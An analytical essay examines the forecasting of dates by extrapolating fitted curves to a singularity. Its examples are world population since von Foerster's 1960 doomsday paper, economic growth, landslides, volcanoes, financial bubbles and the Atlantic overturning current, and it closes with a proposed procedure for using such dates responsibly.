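| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed transition | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The new mode exists for a long time before anyone notices it in the totals. Suppose an old economy of size 1,000 doubles every 900 years, and a new sector of size 1 doubles every 15 years. The new sector overtakes the old economy after about 152 years. Each grows at a constant rate, but their combined doubling time, calculated from their combined growth rate in each year, falls steeply.

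| Year | Doubling time of the whole economy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 148 years |
| 120 | 74 years |
| 140 | 40 years |
| 160 | 25 years |
| 180 | 19 years |
| Far future | 15 years |

The new sector doubles every 15 years throughout, so the mechanism of growth never changes. But an economist in year 140 who drew a line through the last two doubling times would find that it reaches zero around year 163, and would conclude from the regime-change argument that the mechanism must change by then. The mistake is in the argument's first step, which is to treat a fitted curve as a real mechanism.

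Hanson reports that a sum of four exponentials fits the history of world output with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The exponentials have an advantage in this comparison, since four of them have eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has at most three. More impressively, a sum of exponentials fitted only to figures up to 1900 predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. A second version, which Hanson prefers because it also describes how the old and new modes interact, predicted only a 22-fold increase.

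Neither version can describe a slowdown. In a sum of growing exponentials, the fastest term makes up an ever larger share, so the overall growth rate can only rise. World output now grows by about 3% a year, so it doubles in around 23 years, not 15. The slowdown that ended the population hyperbola is therefore a problem for Hanson too.

On this view, the next change of regime would be an acceleration. If it resembled earlier ones, the preferred version implies an economy that doubles every one to three weeks. Hanson found it much harder to estimate when the change would come. One rule, based on how much the economy grew during earlier modes, gave 1976 or 1996, and a slightly different rule gave 2067 or 2075.

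In the discussion of Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman pointed out that this picture again implies a singularity if the pattern continues. Each of Hanson's modes grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. If one mode lasts 1,000 years, the next 10 years, the next five weeks, and so on, infinitely many modes fit into about 1,010 years. Hanson considered an endless series unreasonable and asked only whether there might be one more mode.

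Garfinkel and Roodman still disagreed about which picture fits the past. Garfinkel tested whether larger populations had grown faster before 1700, and could not rule out plain exponential growth. He also gave some weight to historians' accounts of how differently foragers, farmers and industrial societies live. Roodman granted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, because the economy in 1820 was surprisingly large under his own model. But he objected that nobody had yet written down a simple law that produces such episodes, or a statistical model that could test the idea against the data. Because the early data are so weak, the regime-change argument has its firmest support in the centuries after 1700, when a new exponential mode could also look like a hyperbola.

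### How long a trend should last

A singularity may not even be necessary for predicting when a trend will end. Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) recommends Lindy's law for trends that nobody understands. By this rule, a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. More exactly, if it has lasted a years, the chance that it lasts at least x more is

a/(a + x)

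so there is an even chance that it lasts another a years. The essay applies this to the rapid improvement of AI since about 2019. After seven years, there is an even chance of at least seven more, and a 22% chance of fewer than two.

The rule is meant to stop people from concluding that a trend is about to end just because it must end eventually. According to the essay, UN forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would soon level off, but in many countries they kept falling. The same mistake is easy to make with a singularity date, which gives the latest time by which the trend must change but no reason to expect the change this year.

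By 1960, the fitted trend in world population had lasted 1,960 years, so Lindy's law gives a 3% chance that it would end by late 2026. The regime-change argument makes that end certain if the equation is right. Someone in 1960 who gave the equation an even chance of describing a real mechanism, and otherwise used Lindy's law, should have put the probability at about 52%. In this case, the singularity raises the estimate far above the one based on the trend's age alone, and the trend did end.

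The advantage depends partly on when the trend began. If it began in 1700, when Yakovenko's curve bends, it was only 260 years old in 1960. Lindy's law then gives a 20% chance that it would end by 2026, and the combined estimate rises only to 60%. Neither method would have led anyone to expect the turn as early as 1968. Lindy's law gives a turn by then a 0.4% chance with the longer history and 3% with the shorter one, while the equation gives no probability.

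METR's time horizons have so far grown roughly exponentially, so their trend has no singularity date. Without one, Lindy's law may be a sensible default for someone who knows nothing else about AI, but a forecaster who knows how much computing power companies are building, or how long it takes to train a new model, should be able to do better.

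## Failing slopes, volcanoes, markets and ocean currents: the same extrapolation used as a warning

Forecasters of slope collapses, volcanic eruptions and market crashes extend a falling line to zero to predict a date. These events happen often enough for forecasters to check their predictions, whereas the singularity date for world population could be tested only once. Climate scientists have used the same method for an Atlantic current that has not collapsed in modern times.

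### The speed of a slope, turned upside down

A rock slope often creeps for years before it collapses, and near the end the creep speeds up. In 1985 the Japanese researcher Fukuzono proposed plotting the reciprocal of the slope's speed against time and extending the line to zero. The volcanologist Barry Voight put the method in a more general form in 1988 and applied it to eruptions. If v is the speed, Voight's relation is

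dv/dt = Av^α

When α is 2, this is the squared law behind the population hyperbola, with speed in place of population. The inverse velocity, 1/v, then falls by the same amount every day. Suppose a slope moves at 1 mm a day on day 0 and 2 mm a day on day 10. Its inverse velocity has halved in ten days, so a straight line through the two values reaches zero on day 20.

| Day | Speed (mm a day) | Inverse velocity (days per mm) |
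|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 18 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 19 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 20 | infinite | 0 |

The acceleration comes from feedback. As cracks grow and join, the remaining intact rock carries more of the load, so it cracks faster. Lei and Sornette (2025), in *Unified failure model for landslides, rockbursts, glaciers, and volcanoes*, interpret the calculated date as roughly the moment when gradual damage turns into runaway rupture, limited only by the speed of elastic waves in the rock. The slope never moves infinitely fast, but rock falling at 10 metres a second moves nearly a billion times as fast as rock creeping at 1 mm a day, so its inverse velocity is practically zero. The same mathematics works better for slopes than for world population partly because population could never make such a jump.

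Measurement errors affect the forecast date less as failure approaches, so the forecast becomes more accurate as the time left to act on it shrinks. If the reading on day 10 is 10% too low, the line reaches zero on day 22.5, and if it is 10% too high, on day 18.3. Errors of the same size on day 19, with a correct reading from the day before, move the date by six hours at most.

A wrong exponent causes a different kind of error. Lei and Sornette collected data on 109 landslides, rockbursts, glacier breakoffs and eruptions, and found that α was most often around 1.7 but sometimes well above 2. A slope with the same speeds as before on days 0 and 10 would fail on day 26 if α were 1.7, and in the middle of day 15 if it were 2.5. The second case is dangerous because the slope collapses more than four days before the straight line reaches zero. A new reading on day 14 would move the forecast to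 day 17, still more than a day late. *A relation to predict the failure of materials* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2016) proposes a version that needs no fitted exponent, but it applies only immediately before failure.

The method looks good in hindsight. In October 1963 a mountainside slid into the Vaiont reservoir in Italy, and the resulting wave killed about 2,000 people. According to *Slider-Block Friction Model for Landslides*, Voight pointed out that a straight line through the inverse velocities could have given the date of the slide more than ten days ahead. In *Towards Landslide Predictions*, Sornette, Helmstetter and colleagues got good results up to 20 days ahead with a friction model. They also studied La Clapière, a slope in the French Alps that had sped up too. Their model placed it in a stable regime, in which sliding can accelerate for a time without ending in collapse. Acceleration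 alone therefore doesn't show that a slope has a failure date.

### Sixteen red alarms

Lei and Sornette write that people have successfully predicted only a limited number of catastrophic failures. They attribute this to the uneven way rock breaks, in sudden bursts separated by shorter and shorter quiet periods. They propose adding waves to the accelerating curve, using a formula like the one Johansen and Sornette fitted to world population.

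Adding waves to the simple formula improved the fit, sometimes greatly. For the 2011 eruption of Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano off Oregon, the new formula gave a date within six days of the eruption, while the simple one was almost a year late. For the 2019 collapse at Veslemannen in Norway, the errors were about three hours with the new formula and nine days with the simple one. The new formula has seven adjustable constants instead of four and includes the simple formula as a special case, so it can never fit worse. Lei and Sornette therefore also used tests that penalise extra constants, and the new formula still did better in most cases. But they fitted both formulas to data up to the last measurement before each event, which would be too late for a warning.

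Lei and Sornette (2026), in *A robust multi-indicator framework for landslide early warning*, ran a harder test by replaying three landslides step by step, using only the data available at each moment. The fitted failure dates jumped about most of the time. At Preonzo in Switzerland, where about 210,000 cubic metres of rock fell on 15 May 2012, the dates settled only briefly, and the range became narrow on the last day. At Veslemannen in Norway, they gathered near the true date only in the final weeks. At Stampa, also in Norway, some forecasts made two or three days before the first collapse were very precise, but they put the failure almost immediately after the time of the calculation. Like Kelly's mirage, the predicted date moved later as time passed.

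Lei and Sornette's warning system therefore does not raise an alarm on a fitted date alone. It relies mainly on two other signs. Fast movements began to make up a growing share of a slope's movements months to years before the collapses, and speeds too extreme to fit the usual pattern appeared days to weeks before. If the fitted curve has no singularity, the system records that there is no date instead of reporting the best one it can find.

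In the replay, the warning level turned red six days before the collapse at Preonzo, about three weeks before the one at Veslemannen and within a day of the first one at Stampa. The rules look promising, but Lei and Sornette wrote them knowing how all three cases had ended. Lower alerts are a burden too, and at Veslemannen the system would have stayed on orange, the second-highest level, for most of the nine months before it turned red.

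At Veslemannen, caution led to repeated evacuations of the area below the slope. Between 2014 and 2019, the Norwegian authorities issued 16 red alarms there, based on speed thresholds and expert judgement, and the slope collapsed only after the sixteenth. Speed thresholds had worked well at Preonzo, where they allowed an evacuation in time, because that slope sped up fairly steadily. Veslemannen instead moved in bursts, mostly in late summer and autumn, and then slowed down again.

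Laboratory work also suggests that the useful signal comes late. *Random forest forecasting of time to failure for Granite hydraulic fracturing* applied the method to 14 experiments in which water pressure split granite, using the rate of tiny cracking sounds instead of speed. The inverse rate was noisy and showed no clear trend until about 40 seconds before failure. *Endo-exo framework for a unifying classification of episodic landslide movements* (2024) found something similar at Preonzo, where the acceleration followed one power law and then switched to another. According to the study, the collapse became predictable only after the switch.

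*Primary creep encodes time to failure across laboratory and natural systems* (2026) reports that the length of the first phase of creep, before the final acceleration, is almost proportional to the time until rupture. If this holds in advance as well as in hindsight, engineers could estimate the date of failure earlier, without waiting for the final acceleration.

### A volcano that missed its date

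Axial Seamount is a good place to test eruption forecasts because it erupts often and, as its monitoring team notes on a blog at Oregon State University (2025), threatens nobody. It erupted in 1998, 2011 and 2015. Before each eruption, magma lifts the seafloor, and the volcano tends to erupt when the seafloor nears a certain height. The team used this pattern to forecast the 2015 eruption seven months ahead, within a one-year window.

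This extrapolation runs up to a threshold instead of down to zero, but it has the same weakness. By January 2021, the seafloor had regained about 2.1 of the 2.54 metres it lost in 2015. Its past rate of rise had ranged from 15 to 80 cm a year, so the last 44 cm could have taken anywhere from seven months to three years. The team gave a window of 2022 to 2026 for the next eruption.

In early 2024 both the rate of uplift and the number of earthquakes rose sharply, and the team forecast an eruption before the end of 2025. None came. Science News' *An underwater volcano off Oregon didn’t erupt in 2025 after all* reported that scientists still have no reliable way to forecast eruptions, especially months or years ahead. In a presentation, Chadwick (2026), one of the forecasters, moved the forecast to the end of 2026 and admitted to "moving the goal posts again". The new date was based on a comparison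 of the uplift and earthquakes with those before the 2015 eruption.

Moving a date is reasonable when new data arrive, provided the old forecasts stay on record. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (Lei, Sornette and colleagues, 2025) describes a formal way to do this for the same volcano. The researchers seal each forecast when they make it, so that nobody can quietly improve it later. The idea comes from an experiment that Sornette's group began in 2009 with financial markets.

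### Why a bubble might have an end date

The physicist Didier Sornette holds that a financial bubble is a period in which prices rise faster than exponentially. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (2010) attributes this growth to imitation. People buy because others are buying, which raises the price, and the higher price attracts more buyers. The model also draws on an economic theory in which investors may knowingly stay in a bubble as long as the price rises fast enough to compensate them for the risk of a crash.

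Leaving out the waves, the formula in *Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2015 Chinese Stock Market Bubble* (2019) is

ln(price) = A + B(tc − t)^m

where tc is the critical time, B is negative and m lies between 0 and 1. At tc the price itself is finite, but its growth rate is infinite. With m = 0.5 and B = −0.05, for example, the price does this:

| Days before the critical time | Price as a share of its final value | Growth per day |
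|---|---|---|
| 400 | 37% | 0.125% |
| 100 | 61% | 0.25% |
| 25 | 78% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 90% | 1.25% |
| 0 | 100% | infinite |

The bubble is most likely to end at the critical time, but it could burst earlier. The critical time marks a change of regime, usually a crash but sometimes a slower decline or just a change in the average growth rate.

This makes it much easier to establish that a bubble exists than to estimate its critical time. Suppose a share's daily growth rate has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% over 300 days. Growth is faster than exponential, so this is a bubble by Sornette's definition. But the critical time is 218 days away if m is 0.2, 100 days away if m is 0.5 and 10 days away if m is 0.8. Real prices vary so much from day to day that it is often unclear which value of m is right.

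### Forecasts under seal

One of the clearest forecasts the group published in advance was for the Chinese stock market. *The Chinese Equity Bubble* (2009) used prices up to 9 July 2009 and put the critical time around 17–27 July. It gave a crash as the most likely outcome but allowed for a gentler deflation. The Shanghai index peaked and began to fall in early August, about a week after the window closed, so the forecast was late enough to miss but close enough to be useful to an investor.

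*Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2005-2007 and 2008-2009 Chinese stock market* (2009) counts this as a success, along with a forecast of the bubble that burst in October 2007. It also reports that other predictions did worse. The economists Thomas Lux and J. Barkley Rosser had criticised the group for a failed 2002 forecast, which extrapolated the pattern of a market that was already falling. The paper argues that predicting the end of a bubble is a separate problem. That is fair, because a falling market has no critical time ahead of it, as a rising bubble does. But readers can judge a forecaster's record only if they can see all the forecasts, including those that nobody would have mentioned afterwards.

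The Financial Bubble Experiment, which began on 2 November 2009, was meant to solve this problem. The group first published only a digital fingerprint of its forecast document, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. It would release the document after the forecast dates had passed, so that anyone could check it against the code. Keeping the forecasts secret also prevented them from influencing the market, and releasing a whole set together made it harder to report only the successes.

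*The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009) separately tested the hypotheses that people can identify bubbles before they end and that they can predict the end dates better than chance. To get the dates, it fitted the formula to many overlapping stretches of each price series, between 110 and 1,500 days long, and reported the spread of critical times. This is better than using one fit because the spread shows how much the date depends on where the data start and stop.

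The sealed sets also show that identifying a bubble was easier than predicting when it would end. The second volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (May 2010) identified seven bubbles but gave a range of likely end dates for only four. The third volume (November 2010) identified 27 and gave ranges for 25.

A count of correct dates from such a set would mean little without comparing it with chance. Suppose each of 25 bubbles was bound to end within a year, and the forecaster gave each a three-month window. Random guessing would get about six right on average, and 11 or more only about 3% of the time. Even 11 would be weaker evidence than that 3% suggests, because bubbles in different markets often burst together, so a single lucky guess about the timing could account for several of them.

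*Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law mode* (2010), a critical study from outside the group, found that the results depended strongly on the length of the period fitted before each crash. It concluded that bubbles do not all appear in the same way, and criticized earlier work for doing too little to check how well the formula fits. The spread of fits in the sealed forecasts partly addresses the dependence on period length, but it does not test whether the formula is right, because hundreds of fits of the same wrong formula could agree with one another.

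### A date for the Atlantic

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. If it collapsed, the climate around the North Atlantic would change severely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged a collapse this century very unlikely, though with only medium confidence. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated that the collapse would come around mid-century.

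Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's line measures the current's stability, not its speed. After a disturbance, a stable current returns to its normal state, but it returns more slowly as it approaches a tipping point, where that state ceases to exist. The effects of disturbances then last longer and accumulate, so the measurements vary more widely and each month looks more like the one before. In the model they use, the square of the rate of return falls in a straight line as outside pressure on the current increases, and the current tips when the line reaches zero.

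Scientists have measured the current continuously only since 2004, so the study uses sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in. To remove the effect of global warming, it subtracts twice the average warming of the world's oceans from these temperatures. In the best fit, stability starts declining in 1924 and reaches zero in 2057. In the same fit, the time it takes for most of a disturbance's effect to fade grows from about four months in the years before 1924 to about seven months by 2020.

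A second method, which fits the whole model at once, gave 2065, with a 95% interval from 2037 to 2109. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's preprint had given 2057, with an interval from 2034 to 2128. The published study also shows how the date depends on the correction for global warming.

| Global ocean warming subtracted | Estimated date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Twice | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
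| Three times | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen inferred the strength of the Atlantic overturning current from the sea surface temperature of the subpolar North Atlantic, minus twice the global mean. They subtracted the mean twice because this agreed best with more direct estimates of the current between 1957 and 2004. An earlier study had subtracted it once, which delays the estimated collapse by 58 years. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledge that their interval for the collapse date assumes the model is approximately right, and that the collapse might be only partial.

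Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, replied that nobody can get a reliable date from these data. They generated artificial data from a system that cannot tip, under disturbances that became more persistent over time. The method that had given 2065 should have found no date, but it produced a finite one in all 10,000 runs. It assumes that a tipping point exists, just as fitting a hyperbola to population assumes a singularity.

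Next they changed the temperature data. Measurements from the 19th century are sparse, so researchers fill the gaps by calculation, which can make early temperatures look smoother than they were. Variation then seems to grow over time even if the current has not changed. This is a serious problem for Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, who had found variation more reliable than their other warning sign because it needs a shorter record. In two other widely used datasets, variation did not rise over the whole period. With the same stand-in for the current, one dataset gave a date this century and another gave one after the year 3000. Other stand-ins moved the date past 4700 or gave no date.

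Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also checked that their model fitted the data well, but Ben-Yami and colleagues found that passing this check does not make the predicted date reliable. Data from a slightly more complicated model of the current passed about equally well, yet the method predicted that model's collapse too early. The date also depends on the pressure on the current growing steadily, which would roughly require the most extreme of the standard emissions scenarios.

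Allowing for the uncertainty in the data, Ben-Yami and colleagues got a range of tipping dates from 2050 to infinity. With the same uncertainties included, they still found that the current had become less stable. That finding describes the past and holds whether or not a tipping point exists, so most of the warning remains without a predicted date. Niklas Boers, one of the team, said when the study appeared that being unable to predict the date was a reason for more caution about emissions.

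Researchers have since looked for warnings that depend less on statistics. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a collapse of the Atlantic current in a detailed climate model and found that the usual statistical signs depended on which period they analysed. They recommend monitoring how much fresh water the current carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. They conclude from this measure that the real current is on its way to tipping, but the measure doesn't predict the year.

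The dispute continues. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) supports the warning, while *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) finds no sign that the current has weakened. Both could be true, since a current can lose stability before it loses much strength. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, climate models agree that the current will weaken until 2100, but none of the latest generation that the IPCC assessed shows an abrupt collapse by then.

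*Predicting tipping points* (2026) questions the assumption, shared by both sides' calculations, that the current would tip by crossing a fixed threshold. Random disturbances or pressure that grows too quickly can tip a system before it reaches the threshold. It is also unclear whether the collapses in climate models are permanent switches between two stable states or long but temporary responses. If either doubt is justified, a line that reaches zero at the right time could still fail to predict the event.

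### How the four fields compare with world population

| Field | Past cases | Mechanism | New data | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | Many, including 49 landslides in Lei and Sornette's collection | Cracks shift the load to the remaining rock; testable in a laboratory | Daily or hourly | An evacuation, and less trust in the next alarm |
| Volcanoes | Many, including 32 eruptions in the same collection, but few at any one volcano | Rising magma breaks rock; its supply can change | Continuous at well-monitored volcanoes | Almost nothing at Axial, a great deal near a city |
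| Markets | Many, though people disagree about which were bubbles | Imitation among buyers, who can also react to the forecast | Daily or faster | Missed profits, or a panic that the forecast helps to cause |
| Atlantic current | No collapse since measurements began; abrupt changes in the last ice age | A tipping point in many models; its position is uncertain | Monthly, but trends take decades to show | Cuts in emissions that have other benefits, and less trust in later warnings |

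The extrapolation is best supported for slopes, because engineers have many past failures to learn from, a mechanism they can test, and daily measurements to correct each forecast. Even so, they use the predicted date of failure as one sign among several. Markets have about as many past cases and even more data, but their mechanism is less dependable because investors, unlike rock, can change their behaviour when they hear of a forecast.

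Of these cases, the Atlantic current is most like world population, because neither has earlier collapses or singularities that we could use to check how often a fitted date is right. Population is the easier case in one respect, since demographers estimate the number of people itself, while Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had to infer the state of the current from temperatures.

World population also lacks a stable mechanism, because families can change how many children they have. Demographers publish new figures every year, so the forecast could be updated, but the equation's doubling time in 1960 was 34 years, and a whole career of annual figures covered only about one doubling. The imaginary slope above doubles its speed four times in less than 19 days. A false alarm about population could also do longer-lasting harm than an unnecessary evacuation, which ends when people go home. The 1960 paper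 mentioned laws or heavy taxes to limit family size, which would affect people's lives for decades.

Forecasts of world output have the same drawbacks and rely on weaker data. Roodman tested his model on earlier periods, much as Lei and Sornette tested theirs on past landslides, but all his tests came from a single history, so they could not show how well such a model would predict another.

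## A procedure for responsible use, tried on world population

Engineers who monitor unstable slopes treat a fitted date as one sign among several and check it against every new reading. Similar habits can make a singularity date useful for a trend that happens only once, such as the growth of world population. Some of the steps below come from published practice, and the others are inferences from failed forecasts.

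1. State the mechanism. A good fit to the past gives no reason to expect a good fit in the future, but a mechanism suggests what could weaken the trend, and researchers can check it separately. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot did half of this in 1960. They attributed faster growth to communication but did not measure it.
2. Fit an exponential and a singular curve to the same data in the same way. Otherwise the method of fitting may decide which curve wins, as gjm showed for the 2025 post on METR's time horizons.
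3. Refit the curve on shortened data and report how far the date moves. A date that keeps moving later as data arrive is a poor guide. Johansen and Sornette did this for population, and Roodman for world output.
4. Give a range of years and never a day. The range should cover other reasonable choices of data and curve, as well as the scatter around one fit. This step is an inference from how little the 1960 margin of 5.5 years covered.
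5. Replace infinity with finite thresholds. No census can show an infinite population, but one can show whether there are six billion people. Davidson's question about economic growth of 30% a year is a threshold of this kind.
6. List the changes that could end the trend, including a slowdown. People who think about infinity tend to imagine a catastrophe or a transformation and forget that growth might just slow down. This step answers Joel Cohen's complaint, in the interview with Gibbs, that von Foerster left out the possibility of people choosing smaller families.
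7. Name in advance the observation that would retire the curve. Without one, its defenders can wait until the date itself. This is an inference too, although Sornette's group sealed its market forecasts for a similar reason.
8. Update on a schedule. Forecasters who choose when to update may do it only when the news suits them. The United Nations has published 28 editions of its population estimates and projections since 1951, according to Our World in Data's *World population growth*. Regular publication also lets others keep score. When Keyfitz compared a thousand population forecasts with later figures, he found "ample room for improvement".

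### The case for the hyperbola in 1960

Someone who followed these steps in 1960 would have had good reason to prefer the hyperbola to an exponential. A simple, fair comparison gives each curve two constants and makes both pass through the same two populations, 610 million in 1700 and 3.0 billion in 1960. The hyperbola then gives 1.58 billion for 1900, and the exponential gives 2.08 billion. Estimates of 1.55 and 1.65 billion are both reasonable for that year. The hyperbola's figure falls between them, while the exponential's is at least a quarter too high.

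This hyperbola reaches infinity in 2026, the same year that von Foerster and his colleagues got from 24 estimates. Without the 1960 figure, a hyperbola through 1700 and 1900 gives 2017 or 2030, depending on the estimate for 1900. Without the 1700 figure, the date is 2033 or 2024. A range of 2015 to 2035 covers all of these dates. It applies only if the pattern since 1700 is the right one to extend, because fits that include earlier centuries can give dates hundreds of years later.

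The equation also gives dates for finite populations. The table compares them with the UN figures in Population Matters' *World population*.

| World population | Equation | UN figures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1980 | 1974 |
| 6 billion | 1996 | 1998 |
| 8 billion | 2003 | 2022 |
| 10 billion | 2008 | about 2061 (projected) |
| 12 billion | 2011 | not projected before 2100 |

These thresholds are easy to check, but the warning came late. Population passed four billion six years earlier than predicted. The first threshold it reached late was six billion, which it passed in 1998, two years after the predicted date.

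### Growth fell short in 1975, population in 1994

The growth rate gives an earlier test. The next table compares the yearly growth that the equation requires, 0.99 divided by the years remaining, with two records of actual growth, one from the UN's annual populations and the other from the World Bank's series, as published in FRED's *Population Growth for World*. Both measure growth from the middle of the previous year to the middle of the year shown. The last column compares the UN's population with the equation's, both at mid-year.

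| Year | Growth required | Actual growth, UN | Actual growth, World Bank | Population relative to equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.48% | 1.64% | – | 7% above |
| 1970 | 1.74% | 2.08% | 2.08% | 12% above |
| 1974 | 1.87% | 1.90% | 1.93% | 12% above |
| 1975 | 1.91% | 1.86% | 1.86% | 12% above |
| 1980 | 2.11% | 1.79% | 1.76% | 11% above |
| 1990 | 2.69% | 1.78% | 1.74% | 4% above |
| 1994 | 3.01% | 1.49% | 1.53% | 1% below |
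| 2000 | 3.68% | 1.35% | 1.36% | 12% below |

In 1975, population growth fell below what the equation requires, and it has stayed below since. Population did not fall below the equation's prediction until 1994.

The delay arises because population's lead over the equation widens while population grows faster than the equation requires and shrinks once it grows more slowly. The lead is therefore largest just as growth begins to fall short. When James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" appeared in *Science* in July 1975, population was about as far ahead of the equation as at any time since 1960, but growth was already too slow to maintain that lead.

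The result depends little on the exact singularity date. Moving that date 5.5 years earlier or later, with the same exponent, puts the failure of growth in 1972 or 1977. A simple hyperbola that ends in 2030, the year Yakovenko fitted, puts it in 1976.

The year growth peaked is less certain. Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* puts the peak at 2.3% in 1963, while Roodman's figures put it at 2.1% in 1968. In the World Bank's series, growth stayed between 2.04% and 2.12% from 1963 to 1971, so a small revision could move the peak by several years. A forecaster who waits for growth to peak may therefore argue for a long time about whether it has. Comparing growth with the requirement avoids this problem, because the requirement keeps rising and even level growth eventually falls short of it.

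A single year's figure can still be misleading. The World Bank's series also shows growth below the requirement in 1961, at 1.36% against 1.50%, after a famine in China had killed tens of millions of people. Growth recovered the next year, and the UN's figures show no shortfall in 1961. Averaging over five years removes this false alarm. In both series, the first five-year period with average growth below the requirement ended in 1977.

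These are modern estimates; those available in 1977 were rougher. The shortfall over those five years was also only about 0.05 percentage points, too small for anyone to have been sure of it. But from 1976 to 1980, growth averaged 1.77% a year when the curve required 2.03%, a much clearer difference. A reasonable observer could have stopped using the curve in the early 1980s, more than ten years before population fell below it.

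The number of children per woman would have been an even earlier sign. Population Matters explains that children born when birth rates were high later become parents, so the number of families grows even while each family gets smaller. Total population growth therefore responds slowly to changes in family size. The 1960 equation contains only total population, so anyone who relied on it alone had no reason to watch births.

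A forecaster would have lost very little by giving up the equation early. Replacing it in 1977 with constant growth of 1.75% a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have given 5.3 billion people in 1990 and 6.3 billion in 2000. The equation gives 5.1 and 7.0 billion, and the actual figures were 5.3 and 6.2 billion. Constant growth would eventually have needed replacing too, since it gives 9.9 billion for 2026, about 1.6 billion too many.

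### What a careful author could have written in 1960

Most of the procedure fits into two paragraphs. A careful author could have published something like this in 1960:

> Since 1700, the growth rate of world population has risen roughly in proportion to its size, perhaps because larger populations produce more inventions. A curve based on this pattern fits better than growth at a constant rate, but it reaches infinity between about 2015 and 2035, so the pattern must change before then. We see a four in five chance that growth will fall short of the curve by the end of 1993, when growth on the curve reaches 3% a year. Families may have fewer children, as they already do in richer countries, or deaths may rise through famine, disease or war. Growth may also speed up in some new way before it slows. If the pattern lasts, there will be four billion people in about 1980 and six billion in about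 1996, and growth will average 1.7% a year in 1966–70, 1.8% in 1971–75 and 2.0% in 1976–80. We will publish a comparison of actual growth with the curve every five years, and we will withdraw the curve if growth averages less than it predicts over any five years.

The main prediction would have come true with many years to spare. It would also have scored well, because a forecast of 80% for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.04, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The 80% is a judgment, rather than a calculation, about how likely the whole world was to sustain growth of nearly 3% a year. A more confident forecast would have scored better.

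The growth figures would have shown the world departing from the curve by the late 1970s. Actual growth was about 2.1% a year in the late 1960s and 1.9% to 2.0% in the early 1970s, above the curve both times, but 1.8% in the late 1970s, when the curve predicted 2.0%. The population figures would have seemed to fit for much longer, since the world reached six billion only two years later than the curve predicted.

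Birth rates also fell by more than death rates did, which was the first item on the list of possible changes. The range of 2015 to 2035 was never tested, because the pattern it depended on had ended long before. The slowdown did not show whether inventions had caused the earlier acceleration, since a population could have more inventors and still grow more slowly because its members want fewer children.

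At least one reader put smaller families first on such a list at the time, before hindsight made it easy. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, describes a letter that von Foerster received in November 1960 from a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia. She had two teenage daughters and a part-time job, and was pregnant again in middle age. She wrote that if women could "have only the children we wished to", overpopulation would soon be under control, and that unreliable birth control and the law left them no real choice. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

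Her letter contains no equation, but in it she identified the change that mattered most and the obstacles to it. It also suggests that a forecaster could have tracked whether women could get reliable birth control. The 1960 paper also called for smaller families, but relied on a control mechanism to bring them about. Her letter suggested that many women already wanted fewer children than they were having.

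### What the exact date gained and what it cost

The woman had read about the paper in TIME, which might not have covered it if the paper hadn't included a date for doomsday. *The New York Times* reported on the day of publication that "a physicist has put a definite date on Doomsday", according to a *Science* news story quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). Newspapers and magazines around the world then covered it too. Von Foerster told the editor of *Science* that he sometimes felt he was "the one who is squeezed to death by the flood of responses".

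He knew how to hold an audience. He had trained as a magician in Austria. MacEachern found in his papers that an earlier draft had people "choke" to death instead of being squeezed. The New York paper also explained that he picked a convenient Friday the 13th near the middle of the range his equation gave.

The paper was still getting attention 66 years later, on 12 November 2026, when the BBC asked a mathematician to discuss it on the radio, as Sarah Hart's *News just in* (2026) recounts. MacEachern told Gibbs that most readers would probably get lost in the mathematics, and that the fixed date and the talk of squeezing "pulled the analysis along". He is probably right, since few people outside demography remember the other population projections of 1960. Some readers drawn by the date will also have learned what hyperbolic growth is.

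But many readers mistook the joke for a result. The paper put the exact day in its title and the margin of 5.5 years in an equation. TIME called 13 November 2026 the "most likely date", though the same article said von Foerster did not really believe in the infinity. In October 2026, DeGeurin's headline in *Popular Science* said scientists predicted the end of the world, without mentioning any condition.

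The deadpan style confused even von Foerster. *Science* sent him a letter it planned to print about the article, and he took it for criticism and wrote a withering reply. Shortly before publication he learned that the letter was a joke and had to rewrite his reply in a hurry. MacEachern still finds it hard to say whether the paper was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick. It is also unclear whether its authors wanted better birth control or some form of compulsion, so a reader persuaded by the warning could have used it to support either policy.

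The date also annoyed demographers, who were best placed to improve the forecast but saw it as a provocation by outsiders. In 1962, the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". His prediction was wrong too, since population stayed above the equation's values for another three decades. Both sides might have learned more if they had agreed in 1962 on what growth rate to expect by 1980.

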